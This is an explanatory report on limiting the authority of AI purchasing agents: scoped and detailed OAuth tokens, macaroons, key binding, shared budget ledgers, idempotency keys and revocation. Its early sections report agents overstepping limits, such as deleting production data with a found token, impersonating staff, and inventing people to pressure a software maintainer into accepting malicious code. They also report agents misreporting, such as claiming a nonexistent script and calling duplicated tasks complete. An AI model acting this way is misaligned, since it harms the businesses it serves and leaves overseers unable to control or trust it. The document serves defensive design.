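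In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Crane blames the agent, Railway's API, and an industry that promotes AI safety faster than it delivers it. gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026) reports that, according to Crane, the token was for changing web domains. But Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says it gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but its setup process did not make the difference clear.

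The token was genuine, so Railway's system carried out the request immediately, as it would have for any other program. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but deletions through the programming interface had no such delay. Another customer had already lost a volume this way on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread, a Railway employee told that customer that the 48-hour period applied only to the website.

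Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later recovered PocketOS's data. Railway (2026) confirmed on 1 May that it had also extended the 48-hour period to deletions made through the programming interface. However badly the agent behaved, a token limited to domain settings would have prevented the deletion, and the 48-hour period would have made it easy to reverse.

Abdelwahab goes further and says that an agent cannot "go rogue" through Railway's newer connection for AI tools, because it offers only a fixed set of actions. That is too strong, because an agent can misuse a permitted action, and a safer connection doesn't help if a powerful token is still stored in a file on the same computer. The agent at PocketOS bypassed Railway's existing protections by using a different route.

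The order for 80 bearings starts in the same way as the PocketOS deletion on Railway, with access left over from another task, here a manager's login. The purchasing system can check that the login is valid, but not whether the manager meant the agent to use it for this order. An order is also harder to undo than a deletion on Railway. Once the supplier has received it, the buyer may need the supplier's agreement to cancel, and the bearings may already have shipped.

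Agents can also leave access behind for one another. In the security tests in July 2026, one agent publicly offered to collaborate with others working on the same challenge and posted instructions for reusing accounts it had left behind. Later agents found and used the accounts. A company that searches only its employees' files for stray passwords could therefore miss some that its agents created.

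Sometimes an agent needs only a person's name, not a credential, to place an order. The agent at the Stockholm café posed as Andon Labs employees in emails to the alcohol licensing department, according to PYMNTS. If an agent can sign emails however it likes, it could also send a supplier an order in the planner's name. The missing check is for the recipient to confirm the sender's identity before acting on the message.

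An agent's own account of which credentials it uses is not reliable. An Andon Labs employee asked an agent built on GPT-5 how it was working with Amazon. The agent claimed to have a script that logged in to the company's Amazon account with saved credentials, filled the basket and stopped before the final button so that a person could approve the purchase. It named the script and listed its inputs. According to Andon Labs, the script did not exist, and the agent did not admit this even when the employee threatened to shut it down. In this case the agent had less access than it claimed. To establish what an agent could do, an investigator would need a list of the credentials it was actually issued and the logs of the systems that received its requests.

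### False claims by other parties

An outsider can mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. For example, if the bearings supplier falsely says it sells bearings only in boxes of 26, the agent may order two boxes, 52 bearings for €4,940, because it believes that is as close as it can get to what the planner wanted. The agent is still trying to do her task, but it is relying on a false statement from a supplier that gains from the larger order.

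Customers of the experimental shops told the agents many false things. A Wall Street Journal employee made up a company rule, told Claudius that it was breaking the rule, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The agent set every price to zero, according to an extract from the newspaper's article posted on Slashdot. Around the same time, it approved buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. The Decoder reports that the agent bought the console for "marketing purposes". Joanna Stern, who wrote the newspaper's account, adds that the staff almost got it to obtain fresh emu eggs. The shop ended more than $1,000 in the red, though the newspaper returned the console.

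These were real purchases, and they show how hard it is to decide what counts as approval. The operators had allowed the agent to choose and buy stock, so it may have been formally authorized to buy the fish. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit for a single purchase, so either a person let it through or the limit failed to block it. Customers had asked for both items, and the agent had no independent evidence that buying them would help the shop.

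A customer of another Andon Labs shop claimed to have a $1 million budget for new language-processing algorithms. Without first trying to verify the budget, the agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4, wrote an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some. The agent described the customer as a client and said it was prepared to move quickly. A person reviewed the email and stopped it before it went out. Without that review, the university would have received a business proposal based on money that did not exist.

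The same report describes a promotion in which the agent offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. Another customer asked for a thousand of these credits, and the agent agreed to give him $50,000 of credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. It also offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After a question about the shop's finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and put the cost of the promotion's orders at about $493,000, against revenue of $40. The orders were later cancelled as a result, so the shop did not actually lose that much. A rule against selling below cost would have stopped the promotion at the first offer.

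Both companies link the agents' credulity to a desire to please. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Andon Labs calls all of its agents very sycophantic, meaning too eager to please whoever is talking to them. This would be a weakness in a purchasing agent whenever it talks to a supplier, whose interests differ from the buyer's. Adding a second agent as manager did not solve the problem at Anthropic, where the manager approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them.

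The experiments are weak evidence of how often an ordinary supplier would succeed. Many of the customers were deliberately trying to trick the agents, and around 70 journalists had access to the agent at the Wall Street Journal. One of them needed more than 140 messages to talk it into something absurd. Human employees fall for lies too, but they would probably stop listening to a customer who had told them a hundred versions of the same story. An agent that answers every message lets a dishonest supplier try again many times with little effort.

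### How often agents exceed their task

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) give some measure of how often agents go beyond their task without anyone tricking them. Seven models made a total of 122 attempts at challenges in simulated computer networks, such as finding a protected piece of data. In 10 of those attempts, AISI counted a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet.

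Nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, or about one in five, included at least one unsanctioned action, for a total of 17 actions. The other two actions came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. There were none in the 44 runs of the other five models. These proportions are less reliable than they look, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

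In that effort, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The project's maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer, who refused. A purchasing agent that could send messages from several accounts might put similar pressure on a manager who was slow to approve an order.

The conditions made such behaviour more likely than in most offices. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to block dangerous activity. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going outside the permitted scope. But agents also exceeded their task in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed. AISI is unsure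 how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and it cannot say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

So the one-in-five figure cannot be applied to purchasing. The effect of an impossible task is more relevant, because ordinary orders can become impossible too. If the price of a bearing rises from €95 to €105, an order for 40 costs €4,200, which exceeds the planner's €4,000 ceiling. The agent should tell her and stop, but if it keeps looking for a way to finish, it might go over the ceiling or use a supplier the company has not approved. The planner can make this less likely by telling the agent what to do if it can't meet her terms, but only a limit enforced outside the agent would prevent it.

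Newer models are not necessarily better at staying within their task. AISI (2026) reported on 28 September that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people will install.

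## Limiting what a delegated credential can do

The purchasing system carries out only what the agent's credential permits. If the credential contained the terms in the planner's message, the system could refuse an order for 52 bearings without knowing why the agent had placed it. South and colleagues make a similar point about buying a flight. They would rather let the agent buy only from booking services that store the traveller's card securely and can enforce a spending limit. If the traveller instead gave the agent his card details and told it to keep to a budget, staying within that budget would depend on the agent's reliability.

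### Why permission to create orders allows 52 bearings

An OAuth permission is usually a scope, a short label such as `orders.create` that specifies a kind of action but none of its details. A token with this scope therefore allows an order for 52 bearings totalling €4,940, because that is below the planner's own limit of €5,000.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang et al., 2026) explains this as a confusion of operators with operations. An operator is a tool, such as "create order", and an operation is that tool together with its arguments, here the supplier, item, quantity, price and address. The planner approved one operation, but the scope let the agent use the operator with any arguments. In simulated attacks that kept the same tool but changed the amount or recipient, scope-based permission allowed every call. Any service that checks only scopes would do the same.

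Narrower scopes help a little. A scope for orders of up to €4,000 would stop the order for 52 bearings but not one for 42, which costs €3,990. Defining a scope for every combination of supplier, item, plant and quantity is impractical. A company with 200 suppliers, 5,000 items and 10 plants would need a billion scopes to cover quantities from 1 to 100. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that scopes also leave out the purpose of the task, the number of calls the agent may make, and any rule that the permission ends when the task does.

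### Putting the order's terms in the permission

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, set out a standard way to request more detailed permissions, known as RFC 9396. Instead of a scope, the agent sends the login server a structured description of what it wants to do. A request for the bearings order might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "purchase_order",
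  "locations": ["purchasing"],
  "actions": ["create"],
  "supplier": "S-1047",
  "item": "bearing-6204",
  "quantity": 40,
  "maxAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "4000.00" },
  "deliverTo": "Plant 2",
  "validUntil": "2026-10-07T17:00:00Z"
}
```

The login server shows the planner these terms and, if she agrees, can include them in the signed token. Her message gave no deadline, so she or the company has to choose one. The standard defines `type`, `locations` and `actions`, but the company must define the other fields and decide which are required. The login server has to reject a request that contains an unknown field or lacks a required one. If the company forgets to make `quantity` required, an agent can leave it out, and the planner is the only one who might notice.

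The signature prevents the agent from changing the terms, but a service still has to compare them with the order.

| Field | Service that must enforce it | What could get through otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| `locations` | Every service that receives the token | Use of the token in the warehouse system |
| `actions` | Purchasing system | Approval of an order by the agent that created it |
| `supplier` | Purchasing system | An order from a supplier the planner did not choose |
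| `item`, `quantity` | Purchasing system | 42 bearings for €3,990 |
| `maxAmount` | Login server, against the planner's €5,000 limit; purchasing system, against the order total | 40 bearings at €105, for €4,200 |
| `deliverTo` | Purchasing system, using the company's own address list | The false address from the supplier's quote |
| `validUntil` | Purchasing system, using its own clock | An order placed next month |

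A company can lose these limits between the approval and the order. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to one person. The system records this correctly but issues a credential with general permission to send mail. The mail service validates the credential and lets the agent write to anyone. Similarly, a purchasing system that reads only scopes would ignore the planner's quantity even if the login server had signed it. Zhou and Zhang's rule is that the credentials and checks must, in practice, allow only what the user approved.

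Combining permissions can also widen them. Suppose the planner wants 40 bearings for Plant 2 and 10 drive belts for Plant 5. Under the usual reading of the standard's common fields, one request that lists both items and both plants covers every combination, including bearings for Plant 5. The agent should send a separate description for each order.

Sharma and colleagues object that such requests need fixed values, which a user may not know in advance. If the planner asked for enough bearings to bring the stock at Plant 2 up to 60, nobody could fill in the quantity until the agent had read the stock records. They also argue that approving each call separately would wear users down. Both objections apply to long or open-ended tasks, but less to this order, where the planner has already given a quantity, a supplier, a ceiling and an address.

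### Narrowing a token before passing it on

An agent that gives part of its task to another agent should give it only part of its authority. Attenuation means narrowing a credential in a way that its recipient cannot reverse. The login server can do this by issuing a narrower token, for example through token exchange, but it must be able to tell which of two permissions is narrower. Lodderstedt and colleagues say that no standard method exists, because the meaning of the fields differs from one service to another. For example, a permission to spend €3,000 at Plant 5 has a lower spending limit than the planner's permission, but it is not a narrower version of that permission because the planner's does not cover Plant 5.

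*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token whose holder can restrict what the token permits without contacting the issuer. It relies on HMAC, a function that computes a short value from a secret key and a message. Anyone with the key can recompute the value, but nobody can feasibly compute it without the key or recover the key from the value.

Suppose the purchasing system issues a macaroon that lets the reorder agent create the bearings order and book its delivery. The system has a secret key, K, and chooses an identifier, "permit-7". It computes the first signature from K and the identifier, then uses each signature as the key for signing the next condition:

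```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "permit-7")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "action is create_order or book_delivery")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "order quantity = 40")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "order total <= 4000 EUR")
s4 = HMAC(s3, "deliver to = Plant 2")
```

The reorder agent receives the identifier, the four conditions and the last signature, s4. It doesn't receive K or the earlier signatures. After placing the order, it wants a freight agent to book the delivery. Passing on its own macaroon would let the freight agent create orders as well, so it first adds two conditions:

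```
s5 = HMAC(s4, "action is book_delivery")
s6 = HMAC(s5, "time < 17:00 UTC on 7 October 2026")
```

The freight agent receives the identifier, all six conditions and s6, and sends them with its booking. The purchasing system uses the identifier to find K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with s6. If they match, it checks the request against each condition. A booking to deliver the 40 bearings to Plant 2, made before the deadline, meets all six.

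Suppose planted text makes the freight agent try to create an order. The request fails the fifth condition, which allows only bookings. If the agent deletes the last two conditions, the purchasing system checks for signature s4, which the agent cannot compute from s6. Adding a condition that allows orders doesn't help, since every condition must hold. In the paper's pseudocode, a service accepts only conditions it has found to be true, so a misspelled condition blocks a request and never widens access.

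The reorder agent still has its original macaroon, with all its authority. If planted text causes it to send that macaroon to the freight agent, the freight agent can create orders too. A recipient can't remove restrictions from a macaroon, but the design doesn't require the sender to add any.

A macaroon can also require evidence from another service, such as proof that the planner is still logged in. The party adding this condition creates a new key and includes two encrypted copies of it, one for the login service and one for the purchasing system. The login service checks that she is logged in and uses the key to sign a second macaroon, which may be valid for only a few seconds or minutes. The agent's software ties the second macaroon's signature to the first, then sends both with the agent's request. This prevents a dishonest service that receives the pair from reusing the second macaroon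 for a request of its own.

López-Alt (2013) formally analysed the method's security in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*, and Birgisson and colleagues report that she proved three versions secure. The larger drawbacks are practical. Only the issuing service can check a macaroon of this kind, because checking requires K, and anyone with K could make a macaroon with no conditions. The bearings supplier therefore could not verify one issued by the planner's employer. Madden (2024), in a presentation on macaroons, shows that ordinary OAuth limits such as scope and expiry time can serve as conditions, but gives the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons.

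### Tying a token to a key

A macaroon still works for whoever holds it. If the freight agent's copy ends up in a log file, anyone who reads the log before the deadline can use it within its conditions. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023), published as RFC 9449, defines a way to make an OAuth token useless without a particular key.

The agent's software creates a private key and a matching public key. When it requests a token, it sends a statement signed with the private key, and the login server links the token to the public key. For each later request, the software signs a new statement containing the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token (a short value computed from it). The purchasing system checks that the signature matches the key linked to the token and that the statement is recent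 and matches the request. It can also store the unique numbers and refuse any request that reuses one.

Someone who copies the token from a log cannot sign these statements. At PocketOS, an agent found a Railway token on the user's computer and used it to delete a database. Key binding would have helped if the private key had been on a different machine. If the key had been in a secure chip in the same computer, the agent might have been able to have the chip sign the statements. Fett and colleagues warn that attackers who can run code inside the legitimate program can create valid statements while that program is online, even if they cannot copy the key.

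In the case of the 80 bearings, DPoP does little to stop the agent from using the manager's leftover password. It shows that a program holds a key but doesn't establish that the program has any right to log in as the manager. If the login server requires only a password, the agent can log in, create its own key pair and receive a token linked to it.

DPoP also doesn't help when the planner's own agent orders 52 bearings. The agent has the right token and key, so its signed statement is valid. The statement covers the web address but not the body of the request, which contains the quantity. Even if it covered both, it would prove only that this agent had ordered 52 bearings. The standard describes a similar problem in which a bank employee could sign statements in advance on a bank computer and use them later on another machine, bypassing the bank's audit controls. The bank can prevent this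 by requiring each statement to include an unpredictable value that its server has recently issued, but an agent working normally would receive that value too.

A site therefore needs to limit what the key's holder may do as well as check the key. *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a prototype website that does both. The site displays a random number, and the agent proves it has a session key by returning an HMAC of that number. The site then applies the access limits the user has set for high-, medium- or low-trust agents and rejects requests outside them. These limits govern which data an agent can reach, so a shop would need to add limits on things such as quantity and delivery address.

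### Choosing permissions from the task

Few planners will fill in nine fields to reorder bearings, so researchers have built systems that work out the permissions from the task, several of which Zhou and Zhang describe. El Helou and colleagues' system issues tokens with the scopes that best match the meaning of the task, and CAPMAS combines such matching with macaroons. MiniScope selects the permissions needed for the agent's proposed plan. Conseca derives its rules only from information designated as trusted, which could keep a supplier's quote from influencing them.

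Matching a task to scopes can't limit a credential more tightly than the available scopes allow. If the purchasing system offers only `orders.create`, even a perfect match for the planner's message lets the agent order 52 bearings. Macaroons only prevent later agents from widening the chosen scope, so they don't correct a poor choice.

Starting from the agent's plan has a different weakness, because the plan may need more access than the task does. Zhou and Zhang would have the agent first compare plans and look for an adequate one that requires only the permissions it already has. Under this rule, an agent that can already order from the catalogue should not ask to read the planner's email as well.

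PAuth, a system by Sharma and colleagues, derives a permission for each complete operation. Every service involved receives the user's task and uses a language model to translate it into the call that the service should expect. For the planner's task, the purchasing system might expect an order for 40 bearings from the approved supplier, at the catalogue price, to the address listed for Plant 2, provided the total is no more than €4,000. The catalogue signs the price it returns and a record of where the price came from, so the agent cannot substitute another figure.

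When the order arrives, ordinary code compares it with the expected call. If the order is for 52 bearings or uses an address taken from a quote, it doesn't match, and the purchasing system asks the planner. PAuth can also handle values that nobody knows at the start. If the planner had asked for enough bearings to bring the stock up to 60, the expected quantity would be 60 minus the signed figure from the stock records.

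The researchers tested PAuth on 100 legitimate tasks in banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping, and on 634 improper calls that changed a value, used the wrong tool or skipped a condition. PAuth allowed all the legitimate tasks and blocked all the improper calls. This is a strong result for a prototype, but the researchers built the benchmark themselves. Even if the 100 tasks were a random sample of real ones, PAuth could still wrongly block up to about 3 per cent of legitimate tasks.

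The test also left out some of the hardest cases. PAuth assumes that the task is unambiguous, that the user has reviewed it carefully and that each service reports its own data truthfully. The researchers expect the language model to make translation mistakes on more complex tasks, but think most would lead to unnecessary questions, because PAuth blocks anything outside the translated task. That is plausible when the translation is too narrow, but if it left out the quantity, PAuth would let the agent order 42 bearings without asking for approval.

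### Exploring first and asking before ordering

All these methods work best when the user or the software can tell at the start what the agent will need. Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that this is often impossible, because agents come up with actions that no scope listed in advance, and a token's contents can't change after the login server issues it. Suppose the supplier has discontinued the planner's bearing and offers a replacement with a new part number for €98 each. Forty cost €3,920, below her ceiling, but her token covers only the old part number. If she had allowed any bearing, the token would also have covered 40 of the wrong size.

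Ibrahim and Li propose that when an agent attempts an action, the system should check whether a delegation covers it, using a current record of who has delegated what to whom. This lets a company change or withdraw permissions during a task. The planner still has to decide whether the replacement bearing is acceptable.

Zhou and Zhang suggest staged permission, which lets an agent explore within strict limits but requires it to ask separately for anything more. For example, a planner who needs a replacement part could first let the agent read the catalogue and stock records and save a draft order, but not submit one. The agent finds the replacement and drafts an order for 40 at €98. When it tries to submit the draft, the purchasing system refuses and specifies the missing permission. The agent sends that information to the login server, which shows the planner the new part number, quantity,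 total and address. If she agrees, the login server issues a token for that order.

*OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) would standardise how the purchasing system refuses a request. The system would return the error `insufficient_authorization_details` and a structured description that the agent could use in its next request. Zehavi, who works at Raiffeisen Bank International, published it as an Internet-Draft, which is not a formal standard.

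The planner should withhold the ordering permission during the first stage, rather than approve it and rely on the agent to request a weaker token. RFC 9396 lets an agent request a token with fewer permissions than she approved, but her full approval stays in force, so the agent could later get the remaining permissions from the login server without asking her.

During exploration, an agent can still copy a false delivery address from a quote into the draft. If the planner misses it, the second token will authorise delivery to that address, unless the purchasing system fills in Plant 2's address from its own list. The first stage should also prevent the agent from sending messages to suppliers, since it can make commitments by email too.

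Asking for approval too often would be tiresome. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval for later calls that stay within its terms, so the agent would not have to ask again if the price of the replacement fell to €97. The purchasing system would still need to record that the agent had used the approval, because a second order for the same 40 bearings would also meet the token's terms.

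## Shared spending limits, repeated orders and withdrawn permission

Even if a token describes the bearings order exactly, the agent may no longer be allowed to place it. Another agent may already have spent the money, the same agent may already have placed the order, or the planner may have withdrawn her permission. To check for these changes, the purchasing system needs records that stay up to date after the login server issues the token.

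### Two agents and one limit

Suppose the planner's agent starts two helpers, agent A and agent B, and gives each a token carrying a copy of her permission to spend up to €4,000. Agent A checks how much of the limit remains and finds €4,000. Agent B checks a moment later, before A has ordered, and also finds €4,000. Each orders 40 bearings for €3,800, so the company spends €7,600 even though both tokens were valid and both agents checked the limit.

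Narrower permissions don't stop agents from overspending a shared budget. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that an agent can copy a narrow permission to two others without widening it, and both can then spend the same last dollar. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents cannot protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending, because none of them checks the total.

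One remedy is to give each agent a fixed share of the limit. *Concordat* (2026) describes software that subtracts the recipient's allowance from the sender's whenever one agent hands work to another. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by giving another agent a negative one. Even without this bug, neither helper could buy the bearings with equal shares of €2,000. For a single large order, it is better to keep one ledger for the whole limit and check every order against it.

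It is unclear how often agents overspend because they draw on a shared limit at the same time. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran a budget, but a rate can't be calculated from known cases alone.

### Reserving the money before ordering

The ledger must check the limit and set the money aside in one indivisible step, so that no other request can read the old figure in between. *Agent libOS* (2026) distinguishes this from a preliminary check, which can reject an order that is too expensive but holds no money for one that fits. In outline, the purchasing system would do the following:

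```
reserve(order_id, order, max_cost):
    in one indivisible step:
        if order_id is already on record:
            if the order is identical, return its status
            otherwise refuse
        if max_cost > available: refuse
        available = available - max_cost
        record order_id, order, max_cost, status "reserved"
```

place(order_id, order):
    send the order to the supplier with order_id
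    if the supplier confirms:
        status = "confirmed"
        available = available + max_cost - actual_cost
    if the supplier rejects the order for good:
        status = "released"
        available = available + max_cost
    if no answer arrives:
        status = "unknown"
        leave available unchanged
```

With a €4,000 limit, the two helpers' orders would go like this:

| Event | Available | Reserved | Spent |
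|---|---|---|---|
| The planner sets the limit | €4,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Agent A reserves €3,800 | €200 | €3,800 | €0 |
| Agent B requests €3,800 and the system refuses | €200 | €3,800 | €0 |
| The supplier confirms A's order | €200 | €0 | €3,800 |

The reservation must cover the most the order could cost. If delivery might add €250, the system should refuse even agent A, because the total could reach €4,050. Every order must also go through the ledger, including any that an agent places by email or on the supplier's website.

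### Repeating an order safely

If an agent gets no reply to an order, the `order_id` in the algorithm lets the agent safely resend it. Engineers call such an identifier an idempotency key. A supplier that supports these keys stores the identifier with the order. If the same identifier arrives again, the supplier's system returns the original confirmation and does not create another order.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with and without these keys in 25,930 simulated tasks involving services such as billing, email and support tickets. The instructions usually told the models to do everything exactly once. When a request had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5 per cent of runs, because they checked before trying again.

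But when the original request was still on its way, the same models produced duplicates in 56 per cent of runs. They looked for the result, found nothing and sent the request again before the original arrived. A purchasing agent could likewise order bearings twice if it checked the supplier's list of orders before the first order appeared there.

Offering keys on every service reduced duplicates from 28 to 4 per cent of runs overall. In 432 retries of delayed requests, agents reused the original key and caused no duplicates. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key. Twice, an agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries produced duplicates.

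These were simulations, and a real supplier may not accept keys. In Li's original set-up, only two of the eleven operations that needed keys accepted them, and he suspects that many real services do worse. The planner also can't rely on the agent to report a mistake. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of the runs with duplicates.

### When the agent changes the order

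An agent may also replan after a timeout. It might guess that the order was too large and place two orders for 20 bearings each, or ask for a later delivery date. The supplier then receives new orders with new identifiers and has no reason to connect them with the original order.

Some designs make this more likely by computing the identifier from the order itself. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) combines the agent's name, the action, its contents and the current time period. An exact retry within that period gets the same identifier. An order for 20 bearings gets a different one, as does the original order if agent B places it or agent A repeats it after the period ends.

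*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes the identifier from selected fields only. If those fields leave out the delivery date, changing the date does not change the identifier. However, the system stores identifiers for only 24 hours by default, so an agent that resumes the task two days later could place the order again. The tool rules in *RetryBench* (2026), a test of how models handle retries, have the same time limit. Under those rules, adding a key to a retry does not prevent a duplicate if the first request had no key.

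Tying the identifier to the planner's request works better. The purchasing system could assign the number "request-318" when she asks for the bearings and attach it to any order the agent submits for that request. Li similarly recommends that the software around the model assign one fixed key to each intended action. If the agent then tries to order 20 bearings under request-318, the system finds an order for 40 on record and rejects the new order. This works whether the agent split the order by accident or to stay under an approval limit.

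The reservation also helps here, but only because the planner's limit is tight. With €200 available, the system would refuse an order for 20 bearings at €1,900. If the agent drew on a €50,000 departmental budget, both halves would go through.

### Orders with an unknown outcome

The purchasing system should assume that an unanswered order went through until the supplier confirms or rejects it. Releasing the money after a timeout can cause the original overspend again. Suppose agent A reserves €3,800 and sends its order but gets no answer. After ten minutes the system releases the money, and agent B uses it to order 40 bearings. Then A's delayed order reaches the supplier. The company has again spent €7,600, even though each reservation was within the limit when the system made it.

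Zhu and Wang show that no choice of timeout removes this risk, because a lost order and a slow one look the same to the buyer. Waiting works if the supplier guarantees to process or reject every order within a short time. Without that guarantee, even a long wait may not be enough. When Li used delays of 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour before checking completed only 84 per cent of tasks without a duplicate or an omission.

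The purchasing system should keep the money reserved and either look up the order by its identifier or resend it unchanged with the same identifier. If the supplier supports neither, a person should contact the supplier. The system should release the money only when the supplier confirms that it has not accepted the order and will refuse it if it arrives later, not when the supplier merely replies "not found".

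Agents sometimes duplicate fewer requests when they cannot check whether the first one went through. In Li's tests, when a service offered no way to look up the result, the strongest models usually asked a person for help and duplicated 13 per cent of requests. When a lookup was available, they relied on it and duplicated around 30 per cent. When GPT-6 Sol was told that the surrounding software would check before any retry, it asked for help less often, and the share of delayed requests it duplicated rose from 50 to 71 per cent.

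The drawback of this caution is that the €3,800 may stay reserved indefinitely. If bearings are urgently needed, the planner, not the agent, should decide whether to approve another order elsewhere, knowing that both deliveries might arrive.

### Expiry and revocation

Suppose the planner finds 40 bearings in a storeroom and wants to stop the order. If her agent's token allows only that order, little can go wrong. A token for general restocking is more dangerous. If the agent malfunctions and places an order every 20 seconds, it can place 180 orders before a 60-minute token expires, or 15 before a 5-minute token does, unless a spending limit or another check stops it first.

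*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) gives the general rule that the number of actions an agent can take after permission is withdrawn is at most its speed multiplied by the token's lifetime. The paper also proposes limiting how many times each token can be used, so that a token good for 10 orders allows no more than 10, however fast the agent works. In the paper's simulation, agents with 60-second tokens made 6,000 unauthorised calls, compared with 50 when each token allowed 50 uses. These results follow directly from the simulation's rules, so they don't show how real systems perform.

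Giving a token a short lifetime helps only if the login server stops renewing it. Programs often hold a refresh token, which lets them get new access tokens without asking the user again. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard way to cancel either kind. It requires login servers to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends this for access tokens.

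How quickly revocation takes effect depends on how the purchasing system checks tokens. A system that checks each token with the login server can refuse the agent's next order, but one that checks only the token's signature and expiry time will keep accepting the token until the token expires. *Revoking Access*, a guide to OAuth, suggests sending such systems a list of revoked tokens to check before accepting an order.

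Under the 2013 standard, a program asks for its own tokens to be cancelled. This is little use if that program is the malfunctioning agent, so the company also needs a way to cancel them itself. The IETF draft *Global Token Revocation* (2026) would let an authorised tool cancel all of a user's tokens with one request. That would stop the agent from renewing its access, but it could also interrupt the planner's other software.

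Services can also notify each other when access changes. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines messages for events such as the end of a session, a change to the information in a token, or a password reset. If the agent still has the manager's password and IT staff reset it, the login server can notify the purchasing system, which can then end any session the agent opened with the old password. This requires both systems to support the messages and the purchasing system to act on them. OpenID's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum requirements for services that exchange these messages.

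### Helpers and queued orders

Revoking an agent's token may not end its helpers' access. For example, a freight agent that got its own token from the login server can keep using it after the reorder agent loses access. *xChk* (2026) describes a system in which deleting an agent also revokes the agents below it and their API keys. With macaroons, the purchasing system can delete the secret key for "permit-7", which invalidates every macaroon agents have derived from it.

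A helper may also have more than one source of authority. If the freight agent works for two planners, withdrawing one planner's permission should not stop the other's deliveries. *VERA* (2026) therefore proposes revoking individual links between agents. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes another method, in which a helper's credential lapses unless its parent regularly proves that it is still running. This limits how long a forgotten helper can continue, although the helper can still act for a short time before its credential lapses.

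Orders may still be waiting in a queue after every token has been revoked. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports tests in which a scheduled action still took effect after a cancellation request unless the receiving service also blocked actions under the withdrawn permission. The purchasing system should therefore check permission again immediately before sending an order to the supplier.

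In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) suggests giving an agent's authority a new version number each time it changes. If an agent queues an order under version 41 and its spending limit then falls, the version becomes 42. When the order reaches the front of the queue, the system rejects it because the version numbers differ. Shajari has tested this only with a simulated stockbroker.

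### Once the supplier has the order

Revoking a token does not cancel an order the supplier has accepted or bring back bearings it has shipped. A later refund does not mean the spending limit worked.

A holding period gives the company time to cancel an order before it reaches the supplier. The purchasing system could hold each order for 30 minutes and notify the planner through a channel the agent can't control. If a malfunctioning agent placed an order every 20 seconds, 90 orders would be waiting by the time the first was due to be sent, and the planner could delete them all. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works in a similar way.

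The delay is useful only if someone reads the notification and the agent cannot shorten the wait. It is a nuisance when a machine has stopped and Plant 2 needs bearings immediately, but a person could check such an order and release it early.

The company can also negotiate a cancellation window, a period after acceptance in which it may cancel without charge. This helps when the company discovers a mistake only from the supplier's reply, for example when it receives two confirmations for the same bearings. The supplier should agree not to ship during the window, or the right to cancel may be worth little. A cancellation request may not reach the supplier, so the purchasing system should keep the money reserved, and the agent should not reorder, until the supplier confirms the cancellation.

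## Checking each action against a policy before it runs

The limits in a token and a ledger of spending are useful only if something checks each order against them before the order reaches the supplier. The language model is a poor choice for this because text planted in a quote can corrupt the check as easily as the order. Engineers instead use a reference monitor, a component outside the model that must approve every action before it runs.

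In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a monitor that checks each action against a policy before it runs. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) lists his three requirements: the monitor must check every access, resist tampering, and be small enough to verify. In purchasing, this means the agent can place orders only through the monitor, it cannot edit the rules or the supplier list, and an engineer can read the checking code and understand what it does.

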